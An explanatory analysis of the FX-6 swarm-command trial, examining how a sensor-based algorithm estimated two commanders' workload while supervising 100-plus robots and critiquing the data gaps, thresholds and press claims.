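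Better robots also cost more, and CCAST had chosen cheap ones so that it could afford a large swarm. With better robots, the commander might have fewer failures to deal with, partly because the same budget would buy fewer robots.

Precise movement through a town is the hardest problem to blame on the equipment of 2021. Taranta and colleagues describe navigation and positioning, especially in cities, as a continuing area of research, which is hard to reconcile with their confidence that better hardware and a few new tactics will be enough. Even if they are right and the operator spends less time on stuck robots, the operator would have to coordinate a raid, a task the RISE operator at FX-6 mostly did not have.

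## How the commander's workload was measured

Blocked drones, lost connections and choosing robots by hand all added to the workload of CCAST's commanders. At FX-6, Adams and colleagues tried to measure that workload every five seconds. They fitted the commander with sensors and used software to turn the readings into a score from 0 to 100. They also asked the commanders to rate their own workload.

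### Two commanders and twelve shifts

The study had two participants, both between 31 and 40 years old. They had joined the CCAST team when it started work in October 2017, had helped build the system, and used I3 for three to eight hours a week. Commander 1 had run shifts at every outdoor trial, while Commander 2 had run them only at FX-3 and FX-6.

CCAST ran twenty shifts at FX-6, and the researchers have data from twelve. They started collecting data once the team had finished connecting its systems and turned to the mission. They then lost the data from two shifts, one of them because I3's hardware failed and the commanders had to change places a few minutes in. The vehicle numbers in the table come mainly from the briefings before each shift. For 14 November, Adams and colleagues give a total of 93 physical robots but list only 86.

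| Shift, November 2021 | Commander | Physical robots | Virtual vehicles | Speech data | Noise data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 80 | No | None |
| 11th, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 26 | No | None |
| 11th, 16:30 (hotel) | 2 | 0 | 26 | No | None |
| 11th, 18:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 17, later 93 | No | None |
| 12th, 08:30 | 2 | 55 | 25 | No | None |
| 13th, 14:30 | 1 | 74 | 20 | Yes | Some |
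| 14th, 08:00 | 1 | 86 or 93 | Up to 118 | Yes | Some |
| 16th, 10:00 (visitors) | 2 | 91 | 30 | Yes | Some |
| 17th, 12:00 | 2 | 118 planned, later 81 | Up to 125 | Yes | Some |
| 17th, 14:00 (joint) | 1 | 31 | 0 | Yes | None |
| 18th, 10:00 (joint) | 2 | 27 | 0 | Yes | Some |
| 18th, 13:30 (joint) | 1, alongside 2 | 140 | 50 | No | None |

The size of the swarm changed with the weather, the state of the network and what DARPA wanted to see, so this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody ran the same mission with ten robots and then with a hundred, so there is no baseline for judging how much the extra ninety added to the commander's workload.

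Other conditions changed along with swarm size. Apart from the hotel sessions, the two smallest fleets, of 31 and 27 robots, were both in joint shifts, after the visitors had gone and the commanders had had two weeks of practice. A low score in those shifts could come from any of these differences. Commander 2 also had both the visitors' shift and the windy, fault-ridden shift the next day, so comparing the two commanders partly means comparing the conditions they worked in. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), which cites the FX-6 study, examines swarm size, which FX-6 did not control.

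#### What two developers can tell us about soldiers

One person commanding such a swarm is enough to disprove the claim that no human could. A sample of two is not a weakness for that purpose, and it makes sense to pick the most capable people available.

Both commanders were developers who had spent four years learning how the system behaved and failed, so their results cannot show how many soldiers could do the job or how much training they would need. On 17 November, when I3 did not display a tactic, Commander 2 fixed the fault during the shift. A soldier would have had to call for help or carry on without the display.

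The same episode also shows why a developer's workload might overstate a soldier's. The repair, which a soldier with a finished product would not have had to make, pushed Commander 2's score into overload. The team also averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and between shifts the commanders often developed software or gave demonstrations. Still, the commanders' years of practice probably matter more than these extra duties, so a newly trained soldier would more likely find the job harder than they did.

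The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. Julie Adams has led development of the workload algorithm since 2008, and Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker worked for SIFT, which developed I3. The researchers report the study's faults in unusual detail, but no one independent assessed the interface or the measure.

### From a heartbeat to a score

The commander wore a BioHarness chest strap under their clothes, which recorded heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, breathing rate and posture. A headset microphone picked up the commander's voice, and a noise meter stood on the table. The experimenter sat at the same table with a monitor showing the commander's view. Before each shift, the experimenter tested the microphone with a spoken sentence and checked the strap, since a heart rate reading of 50 or below usually meant that it was in the wrong place. The researchers had never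 used these sensors outside a laboratory.

The algorithm comes from a doctoral dissertation, *An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture* (2019). It divides workload into five components: cognitive, physical, auditory, speech and visual. At FX-6 it estimated all of these except visual workload from the sensors.

The software reduces the last 30 seconds of a signal, such as heart rate, to four numbers: the mean, the variance, the slope of the trend over the whole window, and the average change from one second to the next. The last two show the direction of change, so the algorithm can distinguish a heart rate of 90 that is climbing from one that is falling. Each component of workload has its own neural network, a program trained on examples, which turns these numbers into an estimate. The software adds the estimates together to produce a new total every five seconds.

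Each 30-second window shares 25 seconds with the next, so neighbouring scores are almost the same measurement. The study produced 12,242 scores covering about 17 hours, which is only enough time for about 2,000 windows that don't overlap.

#### Where the networks learned what workload is

Training the network requires examples labelled with the correct workload, which can't be measured directly. The researchers therefore took the labels from IMPRINT Pro, a program for modelling human tasks. An analyst enters when each task starts and stops and how much it demands of each workload component. A conversation, for example, counts as 4.0 for speech. The network then learns to reproduce these values from the sensor readings.

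*Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions* (Heard, Baskaran and Adams, 2022) puts "ground-truth" in quotation marks when describing these values, with good reason. They are the model's estimates of how demanding a task should be, which may differ from how demanding a particular person finds it. A score of 45 at FX-6 therefore means roughly that the commander's readings resembled those of a laboratory participant doing tasks that the model rated at 45.

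The researchers could not write such a model for FX-6 because nobody knew beforehand what the commander would be doing at any given minute. They reused the networks from *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020), an experiment with software that took over tasks when people had too much to do. Its eighteen participants, whose average age was 25, each supervised one simulated aircraft. They walked between screens to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick, reset lights and gauges, manage fuel pumps and answer radio calls. In the hardest condition, twenty lights or gauges went out of range every minute.

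#### The formula

To put the total on a scale of 0 to 100, Adams and colleagues used

score = 100 × (*R* + *M*) / 70.4

Here *R* is the sum of the components the networks estimated, *M* is the sum of the values substituted for missing components, and 70.4 is the highest total in the model for the single-aircraft task. A score of 25 or less counts as underload, 60 or more as overload, and anything in between as normal load.

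In an invented example, the networks give a quiet minute values of 12 for cognitive workload, 3 for physical, 2 for auditory and 1 for speech, so *R* is 18. They give no value for visual workload, so the model supplies one, *M*, of 14. The score is 100 × (18 + 14) / 70.4, or about 45, which is normal. In a busy minute, the four values rise to 18, 6, 3 and 3, so *R* is 30. *M* is still 14, and the score is 62.5, which is overload. If the commander's true visual workload in that minute were 10, using it instead of 14 would give a score of about 57, which is normal.

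The sum formally weights every component equally, but the components have very different ranges. In *SAHRTA*, cognitive workload could reach 22 and speech only 4. Going from silence to constant talking can therefore add at most about 6 points to the score.

In *SAHRTA*, participants working without any help from the software averaged 9.8 in the underload condition, 28.7 under normal load and 44.0 in the overload condition, before scaling. Dividing these scores by 70.4 and multiplying by 100 gives about 14, 41 and 63. The overload threshold of 60 is therefore just below the average for a task designed to overload people. Scores in that condition varied enough that many would have fallen below 60 and counted as normal, so a "normal" score at FX-6 can include very hard work.

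The 70.4 is also somewhat doubtful, because Heard and colleagues gave the top of the range as 62 in *SAHRTA*, and Adams and colleagues do not explain the difference. If they had divided by 62 and kept the same thresholds, every score of 53 or more would have counted as overload.

### What filled the gaps

Only the heart, breathing and posture readings were anywhere near complete.

| Component | What the estimate used | What was missing at FX-6 |
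|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate, variation between heartbeats, variation in noise | Most noise readings |
| Physical | Heart rate, breathing rate, posture | Little, but stress distorts the score |
| Auditory | Variation in noise | Most noise readings |
| Speech | Rate, pitch and loudness of speech, and whether the commander was speaking | Six of the twelve shifts |
| Visual | An average from the single-aircraft model | Everything |

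#### Vision

The commanders' headset ruled out eye tracking, so the team discussed buying a different one but gave it a low priority. Adams and colleagues instead increased every score by the model's average value for someone supervising one aircraft.

They do not state the amount in points, but they publish component scores alongside overall scores for selected minutes in three shifts. Working back from those gives about 19.5 points out of 100. The auditory component usually added about five more, so a commander's score was already near 25, the limit for underload, before the other three components were added. The study recorded no underload, but the method could hardly have detected it.

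Adams and colleagues justify using the average by arguing that all the components are very unlikely to peak together. That is a good reason not to use the maximum instead, but visual workload still varies. A commander must have used their eyes more when searching a crowded launch zone for stuck drones than when waiting for the network to restart. The fixed value leaves out this difference and probably makes the scores too low when there was most to look at.

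#### Noise and speech

A factory setting made the noise meter stop recording, and nobody managed to fix the problem during the trial. In five shifts the meter worked some of the time and gave 35,562 usable readings, or 21.9% of the readings for those shifts. The other seven shifts had no usable readings.

Adams and colleagues replaced the bad readings with random values drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and spread as the good readings (60.75 and 6.00 decibels). They kept these values within the range the meter had recorded. The replacements give a realistic level of noise for the event as a whole, but they look much the same in any half-minute, whether the room is quiet or three people are talking to the commander, so they cannot show when auditory workload rose or fell. In the last joint shift, which had no real noise readings, every published auditory score lay between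 about 50 and 59.

The random readings also went into the cognitive network, where they matter more because cognitive workload has the largest influence on the total. That network's other inputs, heart rate and the variation in time between heartbeats, were real measurements.

Speech data were missing for half the shifts. The team lacked a component during the four hotel sessions, an experimenter made a mistake on 12 November, and the microphone recorded only two minutes of the final shift. The researchers again used the model's average in place of the missing data. This is the least serious of the gaps because speech can add little to the total.

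#### Stress

Two of the algorithm's three inputs for physical workload, heart rate and breathing rate, rise with anxiety as well as with movement. At 10:00 on 16 November, seconds before launching the mission plan in front of the visitors, Commander 2 rated their stress at 6 out of 7 and their physical effort at 2. The algorithm gave a physical workload score of 61 out of 100 for that minute. Adams and colleagues accept that the commander was not moving enough to justify that score.

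The published figures suggest that every ten points of physical score add about two to the total. A false rise of 40 points in the physical score would therefore add about eight, enough to lift a total of 53 into overload. The participants in *SAHRTA* rated their stress at an average of only 2.7 out of 9, so the experiment was a poor test of how well the method works for a frightened or harassed person.

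The algorithm is partly protected against this because it looks at changes in a signal as well as its level, and it keeps the components separate, so stress need not affect them all equally. Adams and colleagues judge that the cognitive score was affected much less than the physical one. The commanders also wore armbands that could record small hand and arm movements. These data would have suited work with hand controllers better, but the algorithm could not yet use them.

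### How the algorithm did in the laboratory

The evidence that the scores are trustworthy comes largely from earlier tests. In *A Diagnostic Human Workload Assessment Algorithm for Human-Robot Teams*, Heard, Heald and colleagues (2018) tried an early version of the algorithm on two groups. Thirty people supervised simulated aircraft, and eighteen worked alongside a robot on emergency-response tasks, such as searching a hallway for hazardous items.

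| Trained on | Tested on | Overall workload classified correctly | Correlation with the task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aircraft | 100% | 0.99 |
| Emergency response | Aircraft | 66.66% | 0.98 |
| Emergency response | Emergency response | 95.67% | 0.97 |
| Aircraft | Emergency response | 90.44% | 0.82 |

The second row is the most relevant to FX-6. An algorithm trained on one kind of work and tested on another still tracked rises and falls in workload almost perfectly, but it detected no overload in the aircraft task. Missing one of three equally common states would by itself reduce accuracy to two-thirds. The change in FX-6 was larger, from one simulated aircraft to a swarm in a town. A rise or fall in a commander's score is therefore safer to trust than its position above or below 60.

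The near-perfect correlations also overstate the method's accuracy. In this version, the visual, speech and auditory values came from the same task model that the researchers used to check the total, so part of the agreement was guaranteed. Later versions estimated speech and auditory workload from sound. The laboratory algorithm also used inputs identifying the participant's current task, which make its estimates more accurate. At FX-6 the researchers did not have this information and set those inputs to zero.

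Heart rate and similar signals also vary between people, and from day to day in the same person, as Heard and colleagues noted in 2022. The researchers did not retrain the FX-6 networks for either commander, so some of the gap between the two commanders' scores may be physiological.

As a further check, Adams and colleagues compared the scores with the field log of tactics and blocked drones and with the experimenter's notes. They published the comparison for three shifts. The scores tended to rise when the commander had more to do, and this is fair evidence that they respond to something real. But the researchers explained the peaks after seeing them, and in a busy mission one can find a plausible cause for almost any peak. The test would have been stronger if someone had marked the busiest minutes on the video without seeing the scores.

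### What the commanders reported

About every ten minutes, the experimenter asked the commander for seven ratings from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high): one for each of the five components, one for stress and one for fatigue. To save time, the experimenter soon said only the commander's name and a single word, such as "cognitive". The researchers then rescaled the ratings to run from 1 to 100, so a 3 becomes 34 and a 6 becomes 83.5.

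After the trial, each commander divided 100 points among the components according to how much each had affected their overall workload.

| Component | Commander 1 | Commander 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 35 | 20 |
| Cognitive | 25 | 40 |
| Speech | 20 | 15 |
| Auditory | 15 | 10 |
| Physical | 5 | 15 |

Both commanders ranked vision first or second, although it was the one component that the sensors did not measure. Because their weights differed, the same answers would produce different totals. If both had rated vision at 6 and everything else at 3, Commander 1's overall rating would have been about 51 and Commander 2's about 44.

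The self-ratings avoid several of the sensors' problems. A commander can tell whether their heart is pounding from effort or from nerves, and the ratings cover visual workload and exist for all twelve shifts. But the commanders were rating a system they had built, and a seven-point scale is coarse. Questions asked every ten minutes can also miss a short crisis. On 17 November, one set of ratings due during a period of high estimated workload was missed because of a distraction. If this happens often, the ratings will over-represent calmer moments, when the commander has time to answer.

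The self-ratings and the estimates both go up to 100, but they are different scales. A self-rating can be as low as 1, while the fixed value for vision alone keeps an estimate at about 20 or higher. This explains at least part of the researchers' finding that the estimates were usually higher.

### Better measurements since FX-6

Adams and others have since worked on several of these gaps. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, Giolando and Adams (2025) tracked the eyes of 64 people while they supervised the same kind of simulated aircraft. Their software estimates visual workload from seven measures, including pupil size, blink rate, and how the gaze jumps and settles. It also splits physical workload into large movements, fine movements and touch, partly using armbands that record muscle activity. This should make it easier to distinguish the work of handling a controller from a raised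 heart rate.

The study's main aim was to predict workload one to four minutes ahead, early enough for an interface to respond. The software's predictions for one minute ahead, based on the last four minutes of visual estimates, had a correlation of 0.63 with the task model, compared with 0.44 for assuming that nothing would change. For four minutes ahead, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.09. However, the difficulty of the task changed every seven and a half minutes, so the software may have partly learned a timetable that a swarm mission would not have.

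Speech measurement has also improved. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) describes software that analyses five-second windows of sound, each starting one second after the last. It first decides whether anyone is speaking, using a loudness threshold that adapts to the background noise. If nobody is, it returns zero. Otherwise it passes the speech rate and measures of loudness, pitch and voice activity to a neural network. The adaptive threshold would be useful in a room like the one at FX-6, although the researchers tested the software on recordings from laboratory studies.

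Pupils respond to light as well as to mental effort, which makes it harder to measure workload with an eye tracker. Karbouj, Gaaloul and Krüger (2026), in *GAZELOAD*, therefore recorded ambient brightness along with eye movements and self-ratings while people worked with industrial robots. In a virtual-reality headset, nearly all the light comes from the display. A commander's pupils could change size when they looked from a pale road to a dark wall, even if their workload stayed the same, so the researchers would have to record the brightness of the image as well as the eyes.

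## What the workload measurements found

The algorithm classified the workload of CCAST's commanders as normal nearly all the time. Adams and colleagues obtained 12,181 usable scores from the twelve shifts, which averaged 46.6 on the scale of 0 to 100. The lowest score was 28.7, above the underload limit of 25. The highest was 70.2, and 377 scores reached the overload threshold of 60.

Those 377 scores are 3.1% of the usable total. The paper gives 3.19%, apparently because the researchers divided by the 11,804 normal scores instead of all usable scores. At five seconds per score, overload accounted for about 31 minutes of nearly 17 hours.

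In the abstract, Adams and colleagues give a rather different impression, writing that the commander's workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions can be right, because a score can cross the threshold many times without staying above it for long. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and at busy times the score went back and forth across the threshold. The longest episode lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. Two others that the researchers timed lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and 2 minutes 10 seconds, and together the three account for nearly a third of all the overload.

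Commander 2 had a higher average workload than Commander 1 (49.6 compared with 44.2) and was overloaded more often (4.8% of the time compared with 1.7%).

### Workload did not follow the size of the swarm

The largest swarms did not produce the most overload, which is evidence against the idea that each extra robot adds a little work. In the table, "v" marks virtual vehicles, and the last column gives the commander's average self-rating, rescaled to 1–100.

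| Shift, November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles | Average score | Share in overload | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 (hotel) | 1 | 80 v | 45.3 | 0.9% | 28 |
| 11th, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 26 v | 51.9 | 9.5% | 22 |
| 11th, 16:30 (hotel) | 2 | 26 v | 47.7 | 0% | 28 |
| 11th, 18:00 (hotel) | 1 | 17 v, later 93 v | 44.2 | 0% | 32 |
| 12th, 08:30 | 2 | 55 + 25 v | 48.7 | 3.3% | 37 |
| 13th, 14:30 | 1 | 74 + 20 v | 44.4 | 2.2% | 35 |
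| 14th, 08:00 | 1 | 86 or 93 + up to 118 v | 43.1 | 0.5% | 37 |
| 16th, 10:00 (visitors) | 2 | 91 + 30 v | 50.5 | 7.7% | 44 |
| 17th, 12:00 | 2 | Up to 81 + up to 125 v | 50.3 | 6.1% | 33 |
| 17th, 14:00 (joint) | 1 | 31 | 41.7 | 0% | 27 |
| 18th, 10:00 (joint) | 2 | 27 | 48.4 | 2.3% | 29 |
| 18th, 13:30 (joint) | 1, alongside 2 | 140 + 50 v | 42.2 | 0% | 38 |

The highest share of overload scores, 72 of 761, occurred in a hotel conference room while a commander was controlling 26 simulated vehicles. Ninety minutes later, the other commander controlled the same number in the same room with no overload. Commander 1 had also handled 80 simulated vehicles that afternoon with very little overload.

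This is good evidence that the number of robots was not the main influence on the scores, but much weaker evidence that adding robots is harmless. FX-6 was not a controlled experiment, and two commanders shared the robots in the shift that had the most. Also, the table counts available vehicles, many of which a commander could leave unused.

That last point matters because people under pressure find ways to reduce their own workload. Mitchell and Samms, in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*, describe several: stopping a task, ignoring a new one, or doing tasks one after another when they were supposed to be done at the same time. All of these can worsen performance. An overstretched swarm commander could bring their workload back to normal by leaving forty drones on the ground and dealing with five, but the swarm would then do less.

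*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* describes two studies that deliberately varied swarm size. In them, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and then rate their workload.

Participants' difficulty ratings depended partly on the previous clip. When the swarm had just grown by two or four drones, they generally rated a given size as no harder, or slightly easier, than when the size had stayed the same. When it had just shrunk by two or four, they tended to rate it as no easier, or slightly harder, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. These differences disappeared after changes of eight drones or more, but accuracy then fell when the swarm grew and improved when it shrank.

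At Fort Campbell the number of working robots could change by dozens within minutes, as hazards neutralized them and the medic revived them in batches. An average for a whole shift doesn't show any effect of those jumps. However, watching 24 dots to spot one that has vanished is very different from commanding a mission, so we cannot tell from the experiment how large the effect would be for a swarm commander.

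### 16 November: launching in front of visitors

Adams and colleagues describe three shifts minute by minute, and these accounts explain the scores better than the totals do. Fifteen minutes before the start on 16 November, the day of the mass launch for visitors, Commander 2 rated their stress at 7 out of 7.

At 10:00 the commander released eight prepared tactics. This took little mental effort, judging by the cognitive part of the score, which was 43.5 out of 100 in that minute and 58.5 twelve minutes later. Commander 1 similarly said that releasing a plan involved little work but high anxiety, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences.

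Afterwards, drones blocked one another above the launch zone, and by 10:03 the commander's workload score was spiking as the commander prepared orders to free them. The trial's highest score, 70.2, came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck and whether those flying back had finished their task or been neutralized.

A second peak followed the medic's visit to the launch zone at about 10:15. The commander queued orders while the crew changed batteries, and issued fourteen tactics between 10:19 and 10:20. The larger launches caused more blockages, and the score stayed above 60 for 2 minutes 10 seconds between 10:23 and 10:25.

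While the visitors were there, the average workload score was 54.9, and 70 of 432 scores (16.2%) were in overload. After they left at about 10:35, the average fell to 48.9 and the share of scores in overload fell to 4.7%.

Most of that later overload came in one episode of 3 minutes 35 seconds, starting at 10:43. The commander was again taking stock, this time of how many robots were active or neutralized and how many drones needed batteries. But the workload score may be too high, because it included a physical score of 63. The commander was standing in a room with two hand controllers and rated their physical effort at 3 out of 7, or 34 on the rescaled range. With a physical score of 34, the total for that minute would have been about 55, which is normal.

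Adams and colleagues attribute such physical scores to stress and, later in the shift, also to fatigue. One of their examples, from 11:20, is doubtful because its cognitive, speech and physical scores are identical to those for 10:20, to the second decimal place. These scores fit the total for 10:20 but are much too high for the total for 11:20, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row.

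The shift was hard partly because the commander had to direct many robots, and partly because the commander had to work out what had happened to robots that had already received orders. I3 could show whether any one drone was neutralized or low on power, but the commander still had to work out the condition of the whole swarm. A better summary of the swarm's condition might have reduced the workload more than a faster way of giving orders.

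### 17 November: overload with almost nothing flying

During the next day's midday shift, the wind gusted at 28 miles an hour and the mobile network kept failing. Commander 2 first tried to launch two drones of different models to see whether they could cope with the wind. I3 crashed at 12:37, just as the order was ready. The commander restarted it and sent the drones out a minute later, but the display did not show the tactic. Repairing that fault raised the workload score to overload at 12:40.

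The longest overload of the trial began at 12:44 and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, with an average score of 65.2. The team was restarting the dispatcher and I3 with 30 virtual vehicles, and the commander kept creating orders by hand that the system failed to carry out. The cognitive part of the score was in overload throughout and the speech part for much of the time, which is consistent with someone solving a problem while discussing it with colleagues. This episode looks more reliable than the previous day's long one because it does not seem to depend on a doubtful physical score.

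Half an hour later, the same commander released a mission plan for simulated vehicles and added more tactics by hand, until over 100 vehicles had tasks. The score rose but stayed mostly in the normal range.

The commander was overloaded when working with two drones and a broken display, but mostly not when working with more than a hundred vehicles that followed commands. This is the clearest comparison in the study because the person, room and day were the same. It supports the idea that the commander's workload depends more on how many robots need help than on how many there are. But the simulated vehicles could not block one another or crash, so the comparison does not show that a hundred physical drones would have been as easy to command.

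At 13:31 the team tried again with physical robots. I3 received no position data for several minutes, and the 3DR Solos, the cheapest and oldest drones in the fleet, began dropping from the sky. Adams and colleagues suspect that the wind tilted them further than their software allowed. Teammates were asking the commander to bring the drones home, but the commander could not issue the orders without position data. Once the data returned, the commander began recalling all the Solos at 13:37.

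The commander spent the rest of the shift trying to move ground robots from the launch zone to a building. The robots did not respond as expected, and having to check what each was doing while discussing the problem with the team leader overloaded the commander again at 13:46. In all, 6.1% of the shift's workload scores were in overload, and two-thirds of those came from the one long episode before any large launch.

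This shift also casts some doubt on stress as the explanation for the high physical scores. At 12:20, before any drone had flown, the physical score was 62, but the commander rated stress, fatigue and physical effort at 2 out of 7 each. The commander may have been moving around in that minute, or the sensors may have been picking up something else.

### 18 November: two commanders, one of them measured

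On the last afternoon, the two commanders each ran half of CCAST's area, but only Commander 1 wore the sensors. Commander 1's scores averaged 42.2 and never reached 60. Adams and colleagues conclude that sharing the work appears to have reduced this commander's workload.

There is some support for this. Commander 1 said the workload was lower and that they trusted Commander 2 to look after the other half. But Commander 2 felt it was higher. They had to put up with more talk in the room, warn Commander 1 about actions that might conflict, and work out which commander had caused something near the boundary. They were also responsible for releasing the mission plan. The study has workload scores only for Commander 1, who found the arrangement easier.

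The comparison with Commander 1's other shifts is also inconclusive. Adams and colleagues call this their lowest average at the training site, but their table lists a slightly lower one, 41.7, for the previous afternoon, when Commander 1 worked alone with 31 robots. Long waits also lowered the average. At 14:20 and 14:30, Commander 1 had nothing to do, and the scores were about 36 and 35.

The score rose to about 52 at 14:50, when the commanders were picking out virtual vehicles by hand. Commander 1 had felt "red lined" doing this kind of work in an earlier shift. But the score stayed well within the normal range, which suggests that a commander can feel overloaded by work that doesn't push the score past the threshold.

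### What the commanders reported

The self-ratings averaged 33 across all shifts, equivalent to about 3 on the seven-point scale and lower than the sensor average of 46.6. The visitors' shift had the highest average self-rating, 44. Because the self-ratings and sensor scores use different scales, the gap between their averages means little by itself. It is more useful to check whether the two measures rose and fell together.

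Across the twelve shifts, the average score and the average self-rating were practically unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. The hotel shift with the largest share of overload had the lowest average self-rating of the twelve, 22.

For the three shifts described above, Adams and colleagues published both values for each minute in which the commander answered. The correlations in the table come from those pairs. A negative correlation means that one measure tended to fall when the other rose.

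| Shift | Pairs of values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 13 | −0.57 |
| 17 November, midday | 10 | 0.49 |
| 18 November, afternoon | 10 | 0.11 |

Ten or thirteen pairs are too few for precise figures, but these correlations are far from the near-perfect ones the algorithm achieved against task models in the laboratory. On 16 November, the commander's self-ratings and fatigue tended to rise during the shift, while the algorithm's scores fell after the visitors had gone. Stress may have inflated the early scores, and tiredness may have made later work feel harder than it was. The commander may also have been too absorbed in the launch to judge their workload well, and the data are not enough to separate these explanations.

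Adams and colleagues use the logs to argue that the scores respond to changes in the commander's tasks, and the three shifts reasonably support this. The self-ratings do not confirm it. Both measures indicate that 16 November was a hard day, but they agree on little else.

#### Stress and fatigue

Stress depended heavily on the occasion. Commander 2's stress ratings averaged 63 on the visitors' day and no more than 27 in each of the other three shifts at the training site. Commander 1's highest average there was 42, reached on 13 November and again in the final shift.

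The two commanders' stress ratings at the site hardly differed, averaging about 34 for Commander 2 and 35 for Commander 1 in the paper's table. The paper's text reports that Commander 2 was more stressed, with averages of 44.67 and 40.41, but those are the averages of their fatigue ratings, apparently put in the wrong sentence.

Fatigue built up during the long shifts. On 16 November, Commander 2's fatigue rating rose from 2 out of 7 at the start to 5 at the end. Commander 2 said that near the end of shifts longer than three hours they probably could not have stood much longer, although sitting down would have solved the problem without affecting their work in I3. The final hotel session was short but also tiring, because it was the fifth that day.

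Both commanders gave lower workload ratings after the visitors' day, though Commander 2's barely fell. Commander 1 credited the reduced pressure, greater familiarity with the town, and new tools the team had added during the trial. Commander 2 thought that practice might have helped slightly, but that the team was still adding robots and capabilities.

#### Questions from colleagues

Talking to teammates added to both commanders' workload, and one singled out a colleague who kept switching between asking for information and asking for new tasks. The commander has to look at the model to answer a request for information and plan an order for a new task, so quick switches between the two force the commander to drop one line of thought and start another.

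The algorithm is poorly suited to measuring this burden because speech adds little to the total, whatever the conversation is about. The other commander thought the burden was not large, except for switching out of virtual reality and back.

This part of the workload may be easy to reduce. A second person could collect requests and pass them on when the commander was ready, as the experimenter did to some extent with radio messages. Northrop Grumman had a separate swarm commander, who may have protected the operator in a similar way, but nobody measured that operator's workload.

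### How firm is the 3%?

A simple calculation illustrates how much the result depends on the fixed value the researchers used for vision, but it does not correct the result.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 46.6. The paper gives a standard deviation of 6.4, but this is an average of the standard deviations within each shift. Including the differences between shifts raises it to about 7.3. The table shows what share of scores would be 60 or above if the visual part of every score changed by the same amount.

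| Change in the visual part | Overload with a spread of 6.4 | Overload with a spread of 7.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| No change | 2% | 3% |
| 5 points higher | 9% | 12% |
| 10 points higher | 30% | 32% |

With visual workload left at the fixed value of about 19.5 points, the wider spread gives almost exactly the share of overload that Adams and colleagues found, so the bell curve is a reasonable approximation. If the commanders' true visual workload was 25% higher, overload would be three or four times as common as the study reports. If it was 50% higher, the commanders would have been in overload nearly a third of the time.

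The visitors' half-hour is even more sensitive, because the commander's workload already averaged 54.9. Another five points would have meant overload for about half of that time.

Nobody knows whether such increases are realistic. Watching a town full of robots seems likely to require more visual attention than watching one simulated aircraft. But the commanders' ratings of visual workload during the shifts were moderate, and no shift averaged above 43. False physical scores also raised some totals, so the errors may partly cancel out.

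The threshold is just as uncertain. Mitchell and Samms, who modelled workload at the US Army Research Laboratory, report that researchers had not agreed on one despite years of work. Their laboratory had used 60, 40 and 7 in different projects, and found it hard to defend any single number to the engineers it was advising. In one of their examples, a tank driver's workload reaches 200 when the tank is moving but only 31 when it is stationary.

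Those values seem to be raw totals, not yet converted to a scale of 0 to 100. On the FX-6 scale, a raw total of 60 would be about 85, and no score came near that. A raw total of 40 would be about 57, and with the wider bell curve roughly 8% of the scores would count as overload. Scaling the scores by 62, the top of the range in the earlier aircraft experiment, instead of 70.4 would raise that share to between 16% and 20%.

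The 3% figure therefore depends on several choices that the trial could not test. The study supports the more modest finding that scores were usually in the middle of their range, rose during launches and breakdowns, and fell again within minutes.

Mitchell and Samms recommend against using a universal threshold. Instead, researchers would first measure workload and performance in people doing the job with an existing system, separately for each stage of the mission, and then compare the results with those for the new system. FX-6 had no such baseline. With one, researchers could interpret a ten-point rise in workload even without knowing where overload begins.

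### Whether the missions succeeded

Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that the commander successfully completed the missions despite the periods of overload. They do not give a mission score for any shift, such as the share of targets found or the number of buildings secured, or compare results during overload with results at other times. The statement therefore rests on the team's own judgement of its work.

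The criteria for success also varied. On 16 November the team wanted to keep the swarm busy in front of visitors, and Commander 2 felt it had gone well. The following midday, the network kept physical robots from flying for most of the shift. At the end of the last shift, both commanders were sending drones to the same part of town, and one commander was still trying to neutralize a fortified artifact. Adams and colleagues do not say whether the attempt succeeded.

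Workload scores don't show how well a commander performed. A commander could have done excellent work during four minutes of overload, or missed half the town with a comfortable score. Mitchell (2000), in *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools*, notes that physical signs of high workload sometimes don't match performance, because people can often cope with a heavy load for a while. People may also report a high workload before their performance suffers. She therefore advises designers to measure performance as well.

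Such a comparison might have been possible at FX-6. CCAST recorded its orders and its robots' activity, and the Navy center's software recorded what the swarms detected. If the clocks were accurate, someone could have used these records to check whether the swarm found less, or left more robots idle, in the minutes after the commander's score rose.

### How the result became "one person can supervise 100 robots"

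Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" in the first line of the introduction. The evidence supports that answer if "supervise" means releasing prepared plans, monitoring the swarm and intervening when something goes wrong, while a team handles batteries, safety and repairs. Two people did this repeatedly, in bad weather and with faulty equipment, and neither had to give up because of the workload.

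Oregon State University, where Adams works, went further in a news release, saying that one person could supervise more than 100 robots "without subjecting the individual to an undue workload". The study's only standard for an undue workload was the uncertain threshold of 60. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* repeated the phrase, and its headline replaced "supervise" with "controlled", which could suggest that one person was steering all the robots.

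The release also gave a larger number, saying that the project had used swarms of up to 250 vehicles. In September 2024, Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* said that the researchers had deployed up to 250 "simultaneously", with one commander for each group. Nothing in the FX-6 study supports this. CCAST's entire physical fleet was 183 vehicles, and the clearest case of one CCAST commander having more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once is the simulated run on 17 November.

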